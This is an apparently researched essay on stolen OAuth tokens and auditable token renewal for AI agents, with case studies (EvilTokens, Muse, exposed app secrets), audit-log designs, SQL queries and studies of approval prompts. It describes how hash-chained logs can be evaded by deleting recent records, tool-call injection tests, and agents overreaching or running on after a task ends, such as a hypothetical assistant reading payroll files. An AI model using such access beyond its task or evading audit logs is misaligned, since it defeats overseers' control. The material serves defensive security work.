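Daily Security Review's *EvilTokens Service Breaches 340 Microsoft 365 Orgs via OAuth Tokens* says the service broke into 340 organizations in five weeks. The Hacker News (2026) uses the weaker word "targeting" for the same campaign. The security firm Huntress first noticed the campaign on 19 February 2026, and its *EvilTokens and the Rise of AI-Powered Phishing* counts 344 victim organizations in a single wave. That count supports the reported number but doesn't show that the attackers kept access to all of them. According to TechRepublic's *Microsoft 365 Under Siege*, Huntress was unsure whether one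 attacker was responsible or several were sharing infrastructure.

Arctic Wolf, another security firm, says the attackers could reuse the refresh tokens to get new access tokens. Describing an earlier campaign of this kind by a different group, Microsoft (2025) wrote that the attacker has access as long as the tokens remain valid. Under Entra's defaults, that could last as long as the attacker keeps refreshing the tokens and nobody revokes them.

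These appear as successful logins in Microsoft's records, and the main clue is where they come from. Huntress' *Microsoft 365 Device Code Phishing is Still Evolving* describes a later wave in April, with 113 successful logins from one hosting company within 48 hours. The EvilTokens campaign had used a different, legitimate hosting platform, so an address alone may not be enough to identify an attacker.

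The targeted organizations had not restricted the type of login the attackers used, which lets a user approve a login on another device. Arctic Wolf recommends that organizations block this method where they don't need it.

The stolen tokens gave access to people's accounts, not to AI agents. The attackers used AI to personalize their messages, and Huntress found no two alike. The case is still relevant because an agent that reads a Microsoft 365 mailbox may depend on the same kind of refresh token, with the same default lifetime.

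### The Muse account token

Muse, a personal AI agent that Meta launched on 8 September 2026, can send email, book travel and make purchases. *Meta patched Muse's zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility* (Columbus, 2026) reports that the security researcher Patrick Wardle disclosed a flaw in Muse's Mac app on 21 September. A malicious program already running on the user's Mac could redirect the app's voice input to another server and capture the token that controls the user's Muse account.

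This was a researcher's demonstration, not a known theft. Wardle used the token to get the location of a linked iPhone and start a Bluetooth scan on it. He could also list the available smart home commands, according to Xakep's *В ИИ-помощнике Meta Muse обнаружили серьезную уязвимость* (2026), a Russian report on the flaw. The token was not tied to the Mac it came from.

Meta keeps the credentials for connected services in a separate store. When the agent makes a request, another program adds the real token as the request leaves the system, so the agent never has it. Wardle did not break this protection, but an attacker who controls the agent doesn't need those credentials, because the agent can already act with the authority the user has given it. PAuth's trusted proxy would have the same weakness if it accepted every request from the agent.

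Meta removed the setting behind the flaw within a day. The company said the practical risk was small because an attacker needed malicious code already running on the Mac. Wardle pointed out that an attacker could trick a user into running such code. Removing the setting prevents new thefts but does not by itself invalidate tokens already stolen.

Muse gives each user a record of what the agent has done and plans to do. Columbus found no equivalent for a company's security team. An employee who gives Muse an API key for a business system doesn't create an OAuth grant, so a tool that monitors only OAuth grants won't detect the connection.

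Meta later disclosed a separate flaw that exposed access tokens on test machines. A researcher had found it about four months before the launch. According to eWEEK's *Meta Muse $300,000 Bug Bounty Security Flaw Explained*, Meta has not said what those tokens permitted or whether it revoked them.

### Application secrets

An attacker can also keep renewing access without a refresh token if they find an OAuth application secret, which lets them log in as the application. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes attackers who searched GitHub for these secrets using ARTEX, a framework of AI agents built for hacking. The attackers' agents then used the compromised applications to act inside the affected organizations. The compromised applications themselves may not have been AI agents.

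The secret serves as a refresh token, as it does for an agent that runs under its own identity. With one-hour access tokens and a secret that is valid for two years, an attacker could get 17,520 tokens in a row. The secret itself therefore needed a shorter lifetime. The authorization server receives the correct secret each time, so its log probably shows an ordinary login by the application, perhaps from an unfamiliar address.

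Attackers can also take such secrets from a system that stores them for many applications. Later in November, Help Net Security's *Azure API Management vulnerability exploited to steal customers’ secrets* (2026) reported an attack on Azure API Management, a Microsoft gateway that often holds the credentials for the services behind it. Microsoft identified the flaw on 18 November and closed it the next day, but the fix did not invalidate any credentials the attackers had already taken. Norway's National Security Authority told all users of the gateway to assume their secrets were compromised and replace them. An attacker can use a stolen credential directly against the service it protects, so the misuse may not appear in the gateway's log.

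### Which safeguards would have helped

| Case | Shorter access tokens | Absolute lifetime | Rotation | Sender constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salesloft Drift | Little, because attackers also took refresh tokens | A little | Possibly, as an alarm | Yes, if the key was out of reach |
| Vercel | Only if the attacker had no refresh token | Yes, if the grant was old enough | Only if Context.ai was still refreshing | Yes, if the key was out of reach |
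| Composio | Little against a thief with a working API key | Almost none | Little in eight hours | Partly |
| EvilTokens | No | Yes, as an upper limit | No | No |
| Muse | Only if the thief could not renew the token | Only if it was very short | Only if the thief had a refresh token | Partly |
| Application secrets | No | Only if it applied to the secret | No | Only if a protected key replaced the secret |

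Shorter access token lifetimes would have helped least in these cases, because the attackers often had something they could use to get new tokens. At Composio, this could have been an API key. Before the breach, customers could set Composio's API to return the access tokens of their connected accounts, so someone with a stolen key could probably have fetched each new token. Composio now hides these tokens from everyone.

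An absolute lifetime works better against slow attacks than fast ones. Suppose every Drift grant had a 30-day absolute lifetime and customers had approved the grants on dates spread evenly over the previous 30 days. Then 40% of the grants would have ended between 8 and 20 August. Because they would have ended at different times over those 12 days, the attackers would have lost only about 20% of their total access time. At Composio, where the main period of concern was just over eight hours, only about 1% of such grants would have ended in that time.

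In the EvilTokens case, a seven-day absolute lifetime would have ended each stolen session within a week. But users would also have had to log in every week, and people who see many login requests may be more willing to approve a false one.

Rotation might have exposed the Drift theft within a couple of hours if both Drift and the attackers had refreshed the same tokens, because hundreds of customers would have lost their connections at once. However, the standards require rotation or key binding only for public clients, and Drift was probably a confidential client because it ran on a server. Rotation would not have detected the EvilTokens thefts, because the attacker had the only copy of each refresh token.

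DPoP alone might not have stopped the Drift attackers, although sender constraint seems the best match for an attack that used stolen tokens from other machines. DPoP doesn't tie a confidential client's refresh token to the key, so an attacker who had both Drift's refresh tokens and its client secret could have requested new access tokens tied to a key of their own. To prevent this, Drift would have had to authenticate to Salesforce with a private key stored outside the environment that the attackers entered. The same applies to stolen application secrets.

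Sender constraint fails against EvilTokens because the attacker starts the login, so the server would tie the token to the attacker's key from the beginning. For Muse, sender constraint would have stopped the thief from using the token on another device, but a malicious program on the Mac could still have added instructions to the user's voice requests.

Composio adopted a cruder form of this safeguard after its breach, restricting each existing API key to the network addresses the customer had used in the previous two weeks. A similar rule would probably have blocked the Drift attackers' requests from Tor. However, Composio's customers got errors with valid keys if their address had changed or they were using a virtual private network.

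### Stolen tokens and overlong use

In all six cases, the danger is that someone other than the rightful holder uses a credential or gets one by deception. In Drift, Vercel and Composio, the stolen tokens belonged to AI products or to platforms that served them. Muse shows how a personal agent's tokens could also be stolen. EvilTokens and the application secrets concern people's accounts and applications in general.

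None of the cases documents an agent that kept using its own token after the task or the user's approval had ended. In the PocketOS deletion, the agent was still working on its task.

This doesn't mean that overlong use is rare. If the project assistant reads payroll files in June with a token that is still valid, no customer complains, no attacker offers the data for sale, and the file service records an ordinary request. Even a company that noticed might not disclose the incident.

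The two problems also need different safeguards. Sender constraint can stop a thief from using a stolen token, but it can't stop the project assistant. An absolute lifetime does more to limit the assistant than it would have done to limit the attack on Composio.

The Vercel breach may involve both problems. If the employee had stopped using Context.ai's deprecated product before the intrusion, the grant had outlasted its purpose when the attacker took the token. Vercel doesn't say when the employee approved the application or last used it.

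## Designs that make token renewal auditable

Google's authorization server probably has a record of when Vercel's employee approved Context.ai's application, because such servers record each grant. The reason a server was still renewing a grant months later is harder to find, because an ordinary refresh checks only the token and the client and involves no decision that could be looked up.

To make renewal auditable, the server would also check the approval and the task against its current policy, decide whether to renew, and record the decision with the facts behind it. Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) take this approach to sessions in *Provable Authority*, a white paper about their company's payment protocol. They say a system must check current authority at each session renewal, instead of relying on checks from when the user joined.

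The authorization server should record each renewal before it sends the new token. If it sends the token first, a crash before the record is written could leave a working token with no record. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) applies a similar rule to agents' actions, which can go ahead only if infrastructure outside the model records evidence of them. The drawback is that renewals stop whenever the log is unavailable, as they do when the authorization server is down.

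### What to record

The OAuth standards described earlier don't define a renewal record. The table shows one possible set of fields, with values from a renewal by the project assistant on 25 May.

| Field | Value on 25 May | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Grant and token family | Grant 413, family 1 | Which approval the token comes from |
| Agent instance | Assistant 7, software version 17 | Whether the same program is still renewing |
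| Approver and approval time | Project lead, 13 April, 09:00 | How old the approval is, and whether she could still give it |
| Task | Project summaries, open at 09:00 | Whether the work was still going on |
| Scope before and after | Read folder, read folder | Whether the permissions changed |
| Token expiry before and after | 18 May 10:00, 25 May 10:00 | What access the renewal added |
| Absolute lifetime left | 48 days, until 12 July | Whether a renewal moved the final date |
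| Policy version | 4 | Which rules the server applied |
| Result | Renewed | Whether the server renewed or refused, and why |

The record should identify the refresh token by a number or a hash, because anyone who stole a log of working tokens could use them. The instance field is reliable only if the agent proves that it holds a key. Without that proof, a thief could copy the identifier along with the token.

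### A log of five renewals

Suppose the assistant's grant has a 90-day absolute lifetime, so the lead reapproved it on 13 April. The company starts logging renewals on 4 May. The assistant renews at 09:00 every Monday, and its access tokens last an hour.

| Record | Date | Scope after | Lifetime left | Policy | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 May | Read, connect tools | 69 days | 3 | Open | Renewed |
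| 2 | 11 May | Read, connect tools | 62 days | 3 | Open | Renewed |
| 3 | 18 May | Read | 55 days | 4 | Open | Renewed with less scope |
| 4 | 25 May | Read | 48 days | 4 | Open | Renewed |
| 5 | 1 June | None | 41 days | 4 | Closed 29 May | Refused |

The scope shrinks on 18 May because a new policy no longer lets unattended agents connect other tools. On 1 June, the refresh token is still valid and the approval has 41 days left, but the server refuses to renew access because the project tracker has reported that the task is closed. The assistant's last access token expired a week earlier, so it can't read the folder. Its software may receive only the general "invalid_grant" error, so an administrator would find the reason in the log.

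An auditor can then search for renewals with no current approval behind them. The first query finds any renewal without an approval that was in force at the time:

```sql
SELECT r.record
FROM renewals r
LEFT JOIN approvals a
  ON a.grant_id = r.grant_id
  AND a.approved_at <= r.renewed_at
  AND a.ends_at > r.renewed_at
  AND (a.withdrawn_at IS NULL OR a.withdrawn_at > r.renewed_at)
WHERE r.result = 'renewed' AND a.grant_id IS NULL;
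```

It returns nothing for this log. The second query looks for renewals after the task had closed:

```sql
SELECT r.record
FROM renewals r
JOIN tasks t ON t.task_id = r.task_id
WHERE r.result = 'renewed' AND t.closed_at <= r.renewed_at;
```

This query also returns nothing, because the server refused the fifth renewal. But if the project office had not entered the 29 May closing date until 3 June, the server would have renewed the token on 1 June, and the query would return that renewal from 3 June on. The log can therefore reveal mistakes that the server couldn't have avoided at the time.

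The third query compares the approver with the history of who could open the folder:

```sql
SELECT r.record
FROM renewals r
JOIN folder_access f ON f.person = r.approver
WHERE r.result = 'renewed' AND f.ended_at <= r.renewed_at;
```

If the lead handed the project to a colleague on 21 May and lost her access to the folder, this query returns record 4. The server renewed the token because policy 4 has no rule about approvers who leave. With the query result, someone can now ask whether the renewal was wrong. The answer depends on whether the company treats her approval as its own or as hers.

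An auditor can also check that every record for a grant has the same final date. If one record has 12 July and a later one has 10 August, a renewal has extended the approval itself.

### Hash chaining

These queries are useful only if nobody has changed the log. A hash function turns a record of any length into a short value. Changing a single character produces a different value, and with a good function, nobody has a practical way to find another record with the same value. In a hash-chained log, the value for each record also depends on the value before it:

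h(i) = H(h(i−1), record(i))

Here H is the hash function, h(i) is the value stored with record i, and h(0) is a fixed starting value.

Suppose an administrator tries to hide the problem with record 4 by replacing the lead's name with her successor's. An auditor who recalculates h(4) gets a value that doesn't match the stored one. If the administrator replaces h(4) too, h(5) no longer matches, because it was calculated from the old h(4). To hide the edit, the administrator must recalculate every value from record 4 to the end of the log.

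A person with full control of the log can do this in moments and still produce a consistent chain. Deleting the latest records is even easier. If the administrator removes record 5, the first four still form a consistent chain, and nothing in them indicates that a fifth existed.

Someone outside the administrator's control can detect both kinds of tampering if they have a copy of the latest hash and its record number. An auditor with h(5) would notice that a four-record log is too short, and that a rewritten log ends in a different hash. This protects only the records made before the last outside copy. Ten thousand agents with five-minute tokens create about 33 records a second, so if the company sends the latest hash to the auditor every hour, somebody could remove up to 120,000 recent records without detection.

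### What the log leaves out

A hash chain protects the records from later changes, but it does not ensure that they were accurate when written. If the server records an approval that the lead never gave, the chain will still be valid. Likewise, the recorded task status will be wrong if the project tracker is wrong.

The log also doesn't record what the assistant did with each token. At 0.19 calls a second, the assistant could make 684 calls in an hour, all between two renewals. The log doesn't show that payroll files have been in the folder since 17 April, four days after the lead's latest approval. An agent's authority can grow in several ways, and the renewal log is best at recording growth in how long that authority lasts.

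Derived credentials are largely invisible too. The dashboard's API key never needs renewal, so it generates no records, and it keeps working after policy 4 removes the permission that the assistant used to create it.

A renewal by a thief with a copied bearer token may look the same as one by the agent. The refusal in record 5 ends renewals, but confirming that all delegated work has stopped requires evidence from the services doing that work.

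### AgentBound's standing delegation

The project assistant's refresh token represents the lead's long-term approval and is used to obtain access tokens. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) proposes a system called AgentBound that separates these two functions.

In AgentBound, the user signs a long-term approval called a standing delegation. The agent cannot use it directly to act; it only allows the system to issue short-lived task credentials. The delegation contains the agent's identity, the maximum scope, the schedule and a fixed expiry date. For the assistant, it might permit reading one folder every Monday until 12 July.

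Before each run, AgentBound does the following:

1. It checks the standing delegation.
2. It fetches the current version of the owner's rules, which Kaul and colleagues call a constitution.
3. It issues a credential for that run, with a task identifier, a scope no wider than the delegation's, a short expiry time and a hash of the rules.

If the owner changes the rules on Friday, the new ones apply on Monday without another approval. This helps when she makes them stricter, but looser rules also take effect automatically. The standing delegation still limits the scope and the end date.

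The procedure doesn't explicitly check that the task is still open, so AgentBound would issue another credential on 1 June unless the lead had revoked the delegation or her rules required the assistant to stop when the project closes. Such a rule would also need a reliable report from the project tracker.

AgentBound then creates a receipt for each action. In one example, an advertising agent tries to launch a campaign. Its delegation permits this, but version 3 of the owner's rules requires a review. The stricter result applies, so the receipt records "Review" as the decision and human approval as a requirement. The agent signs the receipt, then AgentBound signs both the contents and the agent's signature. A later change to either would invalidate AgentBound's signature.

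An auditor can look up the rules cited in the receipt and apply them to the recorded action to see whether the decision follows. This works only if the company keeps every old version of the rules. The check also can't reveal a false input. If the receipt wrongly records the campaign as low-risk, repeating the decision will give the same wrong answer.

Kaul and colleagues say receipts go into a tamper-evident ledger, but they assume the ledger exists and don't describe how it works. They define a benchmark that would measure correct decisions, forbidden actions that get through, valid receipts and delay, but report no results. There is no experimental evidence yet that AgentBound makes fewer mistakes than an ordinary refresh loop.

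Muruaga's system, which uses a signed record of the agent's authority and evidence for each action, has had more testing. In one set of tests, he inserted an attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate one. The success rate of attempts to send data out fell from 75–100% to zero in the four domains of AgentDojo, an existing benchmark. The checks took 0.24 milliseconds at the 99th percentile, but task performance fell by 8.6 and 13.9 percentage points in the two settings tested. These figures concern which actions the system permits, not how well an auditor could use its evidence. Like Kaul and colleagues, Muruaga assumes that no attacker can tamper with the log.

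### A token signed by the user

In the five-renewal log, the only evidence of the lead's approval comes from the authorization server. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose that the user sign the approval herself. Their framework extends OpenID Connect, a standard for logging in that builds on OAuth, and uses three tokens:

| Token | Signed or issued by | Contents |
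|---|---|---|
| User's ID token | The login provider | Who the user is |
| Agent-ID token | The login provider, after the agent's registration | Which agent it is, and optionally its abilities and limits |
| Delegation token | The user | References to both ID tokens, the scope, and conditions such as an expiry time |

A service that receives the delegation token can check that this user authorized this agent. The token may also contain a summary of the agent's goal, an address for checking revocation and an address for sending logs.

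Each of the assistant's renewal records could include a hash of the lead's delegation token, so that the server could not invent an approval without her signing key. The server would still have to check her current rights, because a signature from 13 April would not show whether she still had access on 25 May. Many users would probably prefer to let the login provider's software keep their signing key, but an auditor would then still have to trust the provider.

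The signature also doesn't show that she understood what she signed. South and colleagues suggest that users write limits in ordinary language, then check the exact rules that a language model produces from them. Without that check, a mistake by the model could become a signed permission.

### Vaults for refresh tokens

A company can log renewals only where it controls them. If every agent stores its own refresh tokens for Google, Slack and GitHub, the company has to collect records from each provider. A token vault keeps the refresh tokens in one place and gives agents only access tokens, so the company can log renewals there.

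Auth0 sells a token vault that supports more than 30 providers. When a user connects her Google account, the vault stores Google's refresh token. The agent's software holds a separate Auth0 token, which it exchanges for a Google access token when it needs to read her calendar. The vault refreshes the Google token when needed. If she revokes access, later exchanges fail until she consents again.

Every request for a new token therefore goes through the vault, so the vault is a convenient place to check whether a task is still open and to record the renewal. But a vault can also renew tokens silently for years. Auth0 says that its vault doesn't handle approvals and that developers should add a separate approval step.

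The agent's software may still hold an Auth0 refresh token. A thief who steals it might be able to use it to get Google access tokens from the vault, though not from Google directly. The vault's operator can block this in one place, which is an advantage over having tokens scattered across many machines.

The vault becomes an attractive target. Composio stored customers' tokens in a similar way, and after its breach it couldn't revoke all of them. A vault makes the most sense for a company that can protect it better than it can protect each agent. The company should keep the renewal log where an intruder in the vault can't reach it.

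### Asking on the user's phone

When a renewal needs a new approval, the user may be away from the machine where the agent runs. Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) lets a client ask for approval on another device. Fernandez, Walter and colleagues (2021), in *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow*, define the exchange, which could work as follows for the assistant on 25 May:

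1. The assistant's software sends the authorization server the scope it wants and something that identifies the new project lead, such as his email address.
2. The server returns a request number and the time for which the request remains open.
3. The server sends a prompt to the new lead's phone, where he logs in and approves or refuses.
4. The software collects the tokens, or gets the error "access_denied" if he refused.

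The standard's example uses a lifetime of 120 seconds, which is too short for someone in a meeting. The client can request a longer lifetime, but the server decides what to grant.

Fernandez and colleagues had situations like a bank counter or a petrol pump in mind, and two of the safeguards fit an unattended agent badly. One is a short message shown on both the phone and the device that started the request, so that the user can compare the two. The user can't do this if nobody is watching the agent's screen. The other is a secret code that the user gives the client before it can send a prompt to her phone. The client must not store the code, so an agent running alone can't supply it.

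The client also chooses which user to ask, so the server must check that this user has authority over the folder. Otherwise, a compromised agent could send its request to whoever is most likely to approve it.

A CIBA response can include a refresh token, so one tap on a phone could start a new refresh loop. The server should omit the refresh token for a single approval.

*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) argues that approval through CIBA cannot keep up with the number of requests autonomous agents make. This is convincing for individual actions, since even a slow agent could send hundreds of approval prompts an hour, but much less so for renewals, because a 90-day absolute lifetime requires only about four approvals a year.

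### Signals between services

The authorization server can refuse the renewal on 1 June only if it has a record that the task has closed. The file service would also need that record if the assistant were running when the project closed.

The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) is a standard format for sending security events between services. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines eight types of event, including a revoked session, a changed credential, a change in a token's contents and a change in risk level. The profile applies to "human or robotic users". Help Net Security's *OpenID Foundation sets new standards for real-time security event sharing* reports that the foundation has approved it as a final specification.

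None of the eight events covers the closing of a task. The authorization server could send a session-revoked event and give the closed project as the reason. If the assistant's token contained a field for the task's status, the server could instead report that the field had changed. Each event has a unique identifier, which the server could copy into the renewal record so that an auditor can trace a refused renewal to the event that caused it.

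An event in this format has an effect only if the receiving service supports it and acts on it. The OpenID Foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026) describes uses for three event types (revoked sessions, changed credentials and changes in whether a device meets security rules), and a product doesn't have to support all of them. A company that invents its own field for task status would have to agree on its meaning with every service that receives it.

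### Do people read the prompts?

Silent renewal extends an agent's access without involving the person who approved it. More frequent approval prompts would involve that person, but people who see many prompts may stop reading them.

The evidence on how people respond to agents' requests mostly concerns individual actions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), some participants reviewed an agent's actions one at a time. They approved 96 of the 238 prompts that showed an action beyond the task (40.3%).

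In the initial randomized sample, participants who wrote rules in advance blocked 25.0 percentage points less overreach than those who decided case by case (95% confidence interval 9.8 to 40.2). Only 16 of the 94 people in that sample wrote rules, so the size of the difference is uncertain. When rules led to a prompt about an overreaching action, participants approved the action 66.8% of the time. But they saw only the actions that their own rules had left open, so this higher rate doesn't prove that writing rules made them less careful.

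The result is still evidence against relying on one broad approval followed by silent renewal, because this approach also requires people to decide before they know what the agent will do. But prompts that let through 40% of overreach are a weak safeguard.

The effect of repetition is less clear. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) examined how people review code written by agents. Over time, approvals rose and reviewers wrote 28% fewer comments. The reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut back most on comments. This fits habit better than growing trust, since a reviewer who trusts the agent more might still inspect its work as closely. But the data are observational, and less inspection may be a sensible response to good code.

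Some users turn the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80, the user had approved actions automatically, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, for example showing a command without its effect on the files. Some reports fall into both groups. Because these are all reports of problems, they don't show how often automatic approval works well.

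*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep working. It suggests that prompts should show whether an action can be undone.

None of these studies tested renewal prompts. People prompted every three months have less chance to form a habit than people prompted a hundred times in an afternoon, but they may also remember less about what they approved. If the prompt is only "Keep access?", the lead has little information to base her decision on. A more useful prompt would list what has changed since her last approval, such as the payroll files, and any keys the agent has created.

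Someone could test this with the design of *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), in which 80 volunteers each made 12 decisions using one of four approval screens. Two of the screens showed the same facts, one in chronological order and the other organized by their combined consequences. A similar comparison for renewals could separate the effect of adding information from the effect of presenting it better.

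### When to ask

The project assistant's 22 renewals between January and June show how much the choice of trigger matters:

| When the system asks | Prompts by 15 June | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| At every renewal | 22 | Potentially everything, if the user investigates each time | Whatever she approves out of habit |
| Every 90 days | 1, on 13 April | Changes before that date | The payroll files, the handover and the closed project |
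| When the risk is high | 2, for the API key and the payroll files | Dangerous requests that someone has classified correctly | The handover and the closed project |
| When circumstances change | 2, for the payroll files and the handover | Changes that a trusted system reports | The API key, and changes that nobody reports |

The closed project in the last row needs no prompt because the server already has the answer and can refuse, as it did in the log.

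Prompting the user when circumstances change seems the best main rule for renewal, because the user then has something new to consider. But it depends the most on other systems. Someone has to label the payroll files, update the list of who can open the folder and connect the project tracker to the authorization server. Prompting based on risk requires classifying actions, but the list can be short if it covers only the riskiest ones, such as creating a permanent key.

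A time limit needs none of this information, so it is the only one of the three rules that still works when every report fails. It is a poor main rule because the prompt arrives whether or not anything has changed, but an absolute lifetime should remain as a backstop. Between prompts, the server can renew tokens silently as long as it records each renewal.

A user with 12 such agents would get about 49 timed prompts a year with a 90-day limit and 146 with a 30-day limit. The shorter limit could easily make her less careful with the prompts that matter, so it should apply only where the data justifies it.

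### What agent frameworks provide

Developers usually build agents on a framework, a set of ready-made software parts. In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) checked three frameworks and the MCP authorization rules against eight security requirements. They ran LangGraph with a scripted agent, inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and read the July 2026 revision of MCP's specification.

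| Requirement | LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen | MCP |
|---|---|---|
| Each permission can be traced to a human's grant | Absent | Partial |
| Delegation can only narrow authority | Absent | Absent |
| Tokens work only for their rightful holder | Absent | Partial |
| Credentials have short lifetimes | Absent | Provided |
| Keys and secrets rotate automatically | Absent | Partial |
| Revocation reaches the services that enforce it | Absent | Partial |
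| A complete, tamper-evident audit log exists | Absent | Absent |
| Something other than the model decides on access | Absent | Partial |

The table covers only default settings. A developer can add any of these features, and none of the three frameworks is presented as an authorization system. The entry for short lifetimes under MCP is generous, because the protocol only recommends them. The ratings also depend partly on judgment. A second table in the paper, which covers what existing standards can satisfy, rates MCP's audit support as partial and its support for rotation and revocation as absent.

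No standard in that second table fully provides a tamper-evident audit log. Token exchange comes closest to recording who authorized whom, but Dantuluri and Sundi rate its audit support as only partial.

They also built a broker, a program outside the model that checks every tool call and records it in a tamper-evident log. The broker withstood 11 attacks on its design and rejected all 200,000 forged tokens. In 2,000 simulated delegations, a compromised sub-agent could reach an average of 1.5 actions, compared with all 8,100 when agents passed on an unrestricted token. Each check took about 2.6 microseconds.

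These results concern permissions and forged tokens. None of the 11 attacks tried to alter the log or delete its latest records, so the test provides little evidence about the audit. The researchers also built the unrestricted system as a model without any of the eight protections, so it was certain to fail. Both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product for the same problem, and they haven't released the broker's code.

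The eight requirements also omit what matters most for a long-running agent. They don't require renewal to stop when the task closes, or the approver to still have the rights she delegated. A system could meet all eight, trace the assistant's token to the lead's approval of 13 April, log everything correctly, and still renew the token on 1 June.
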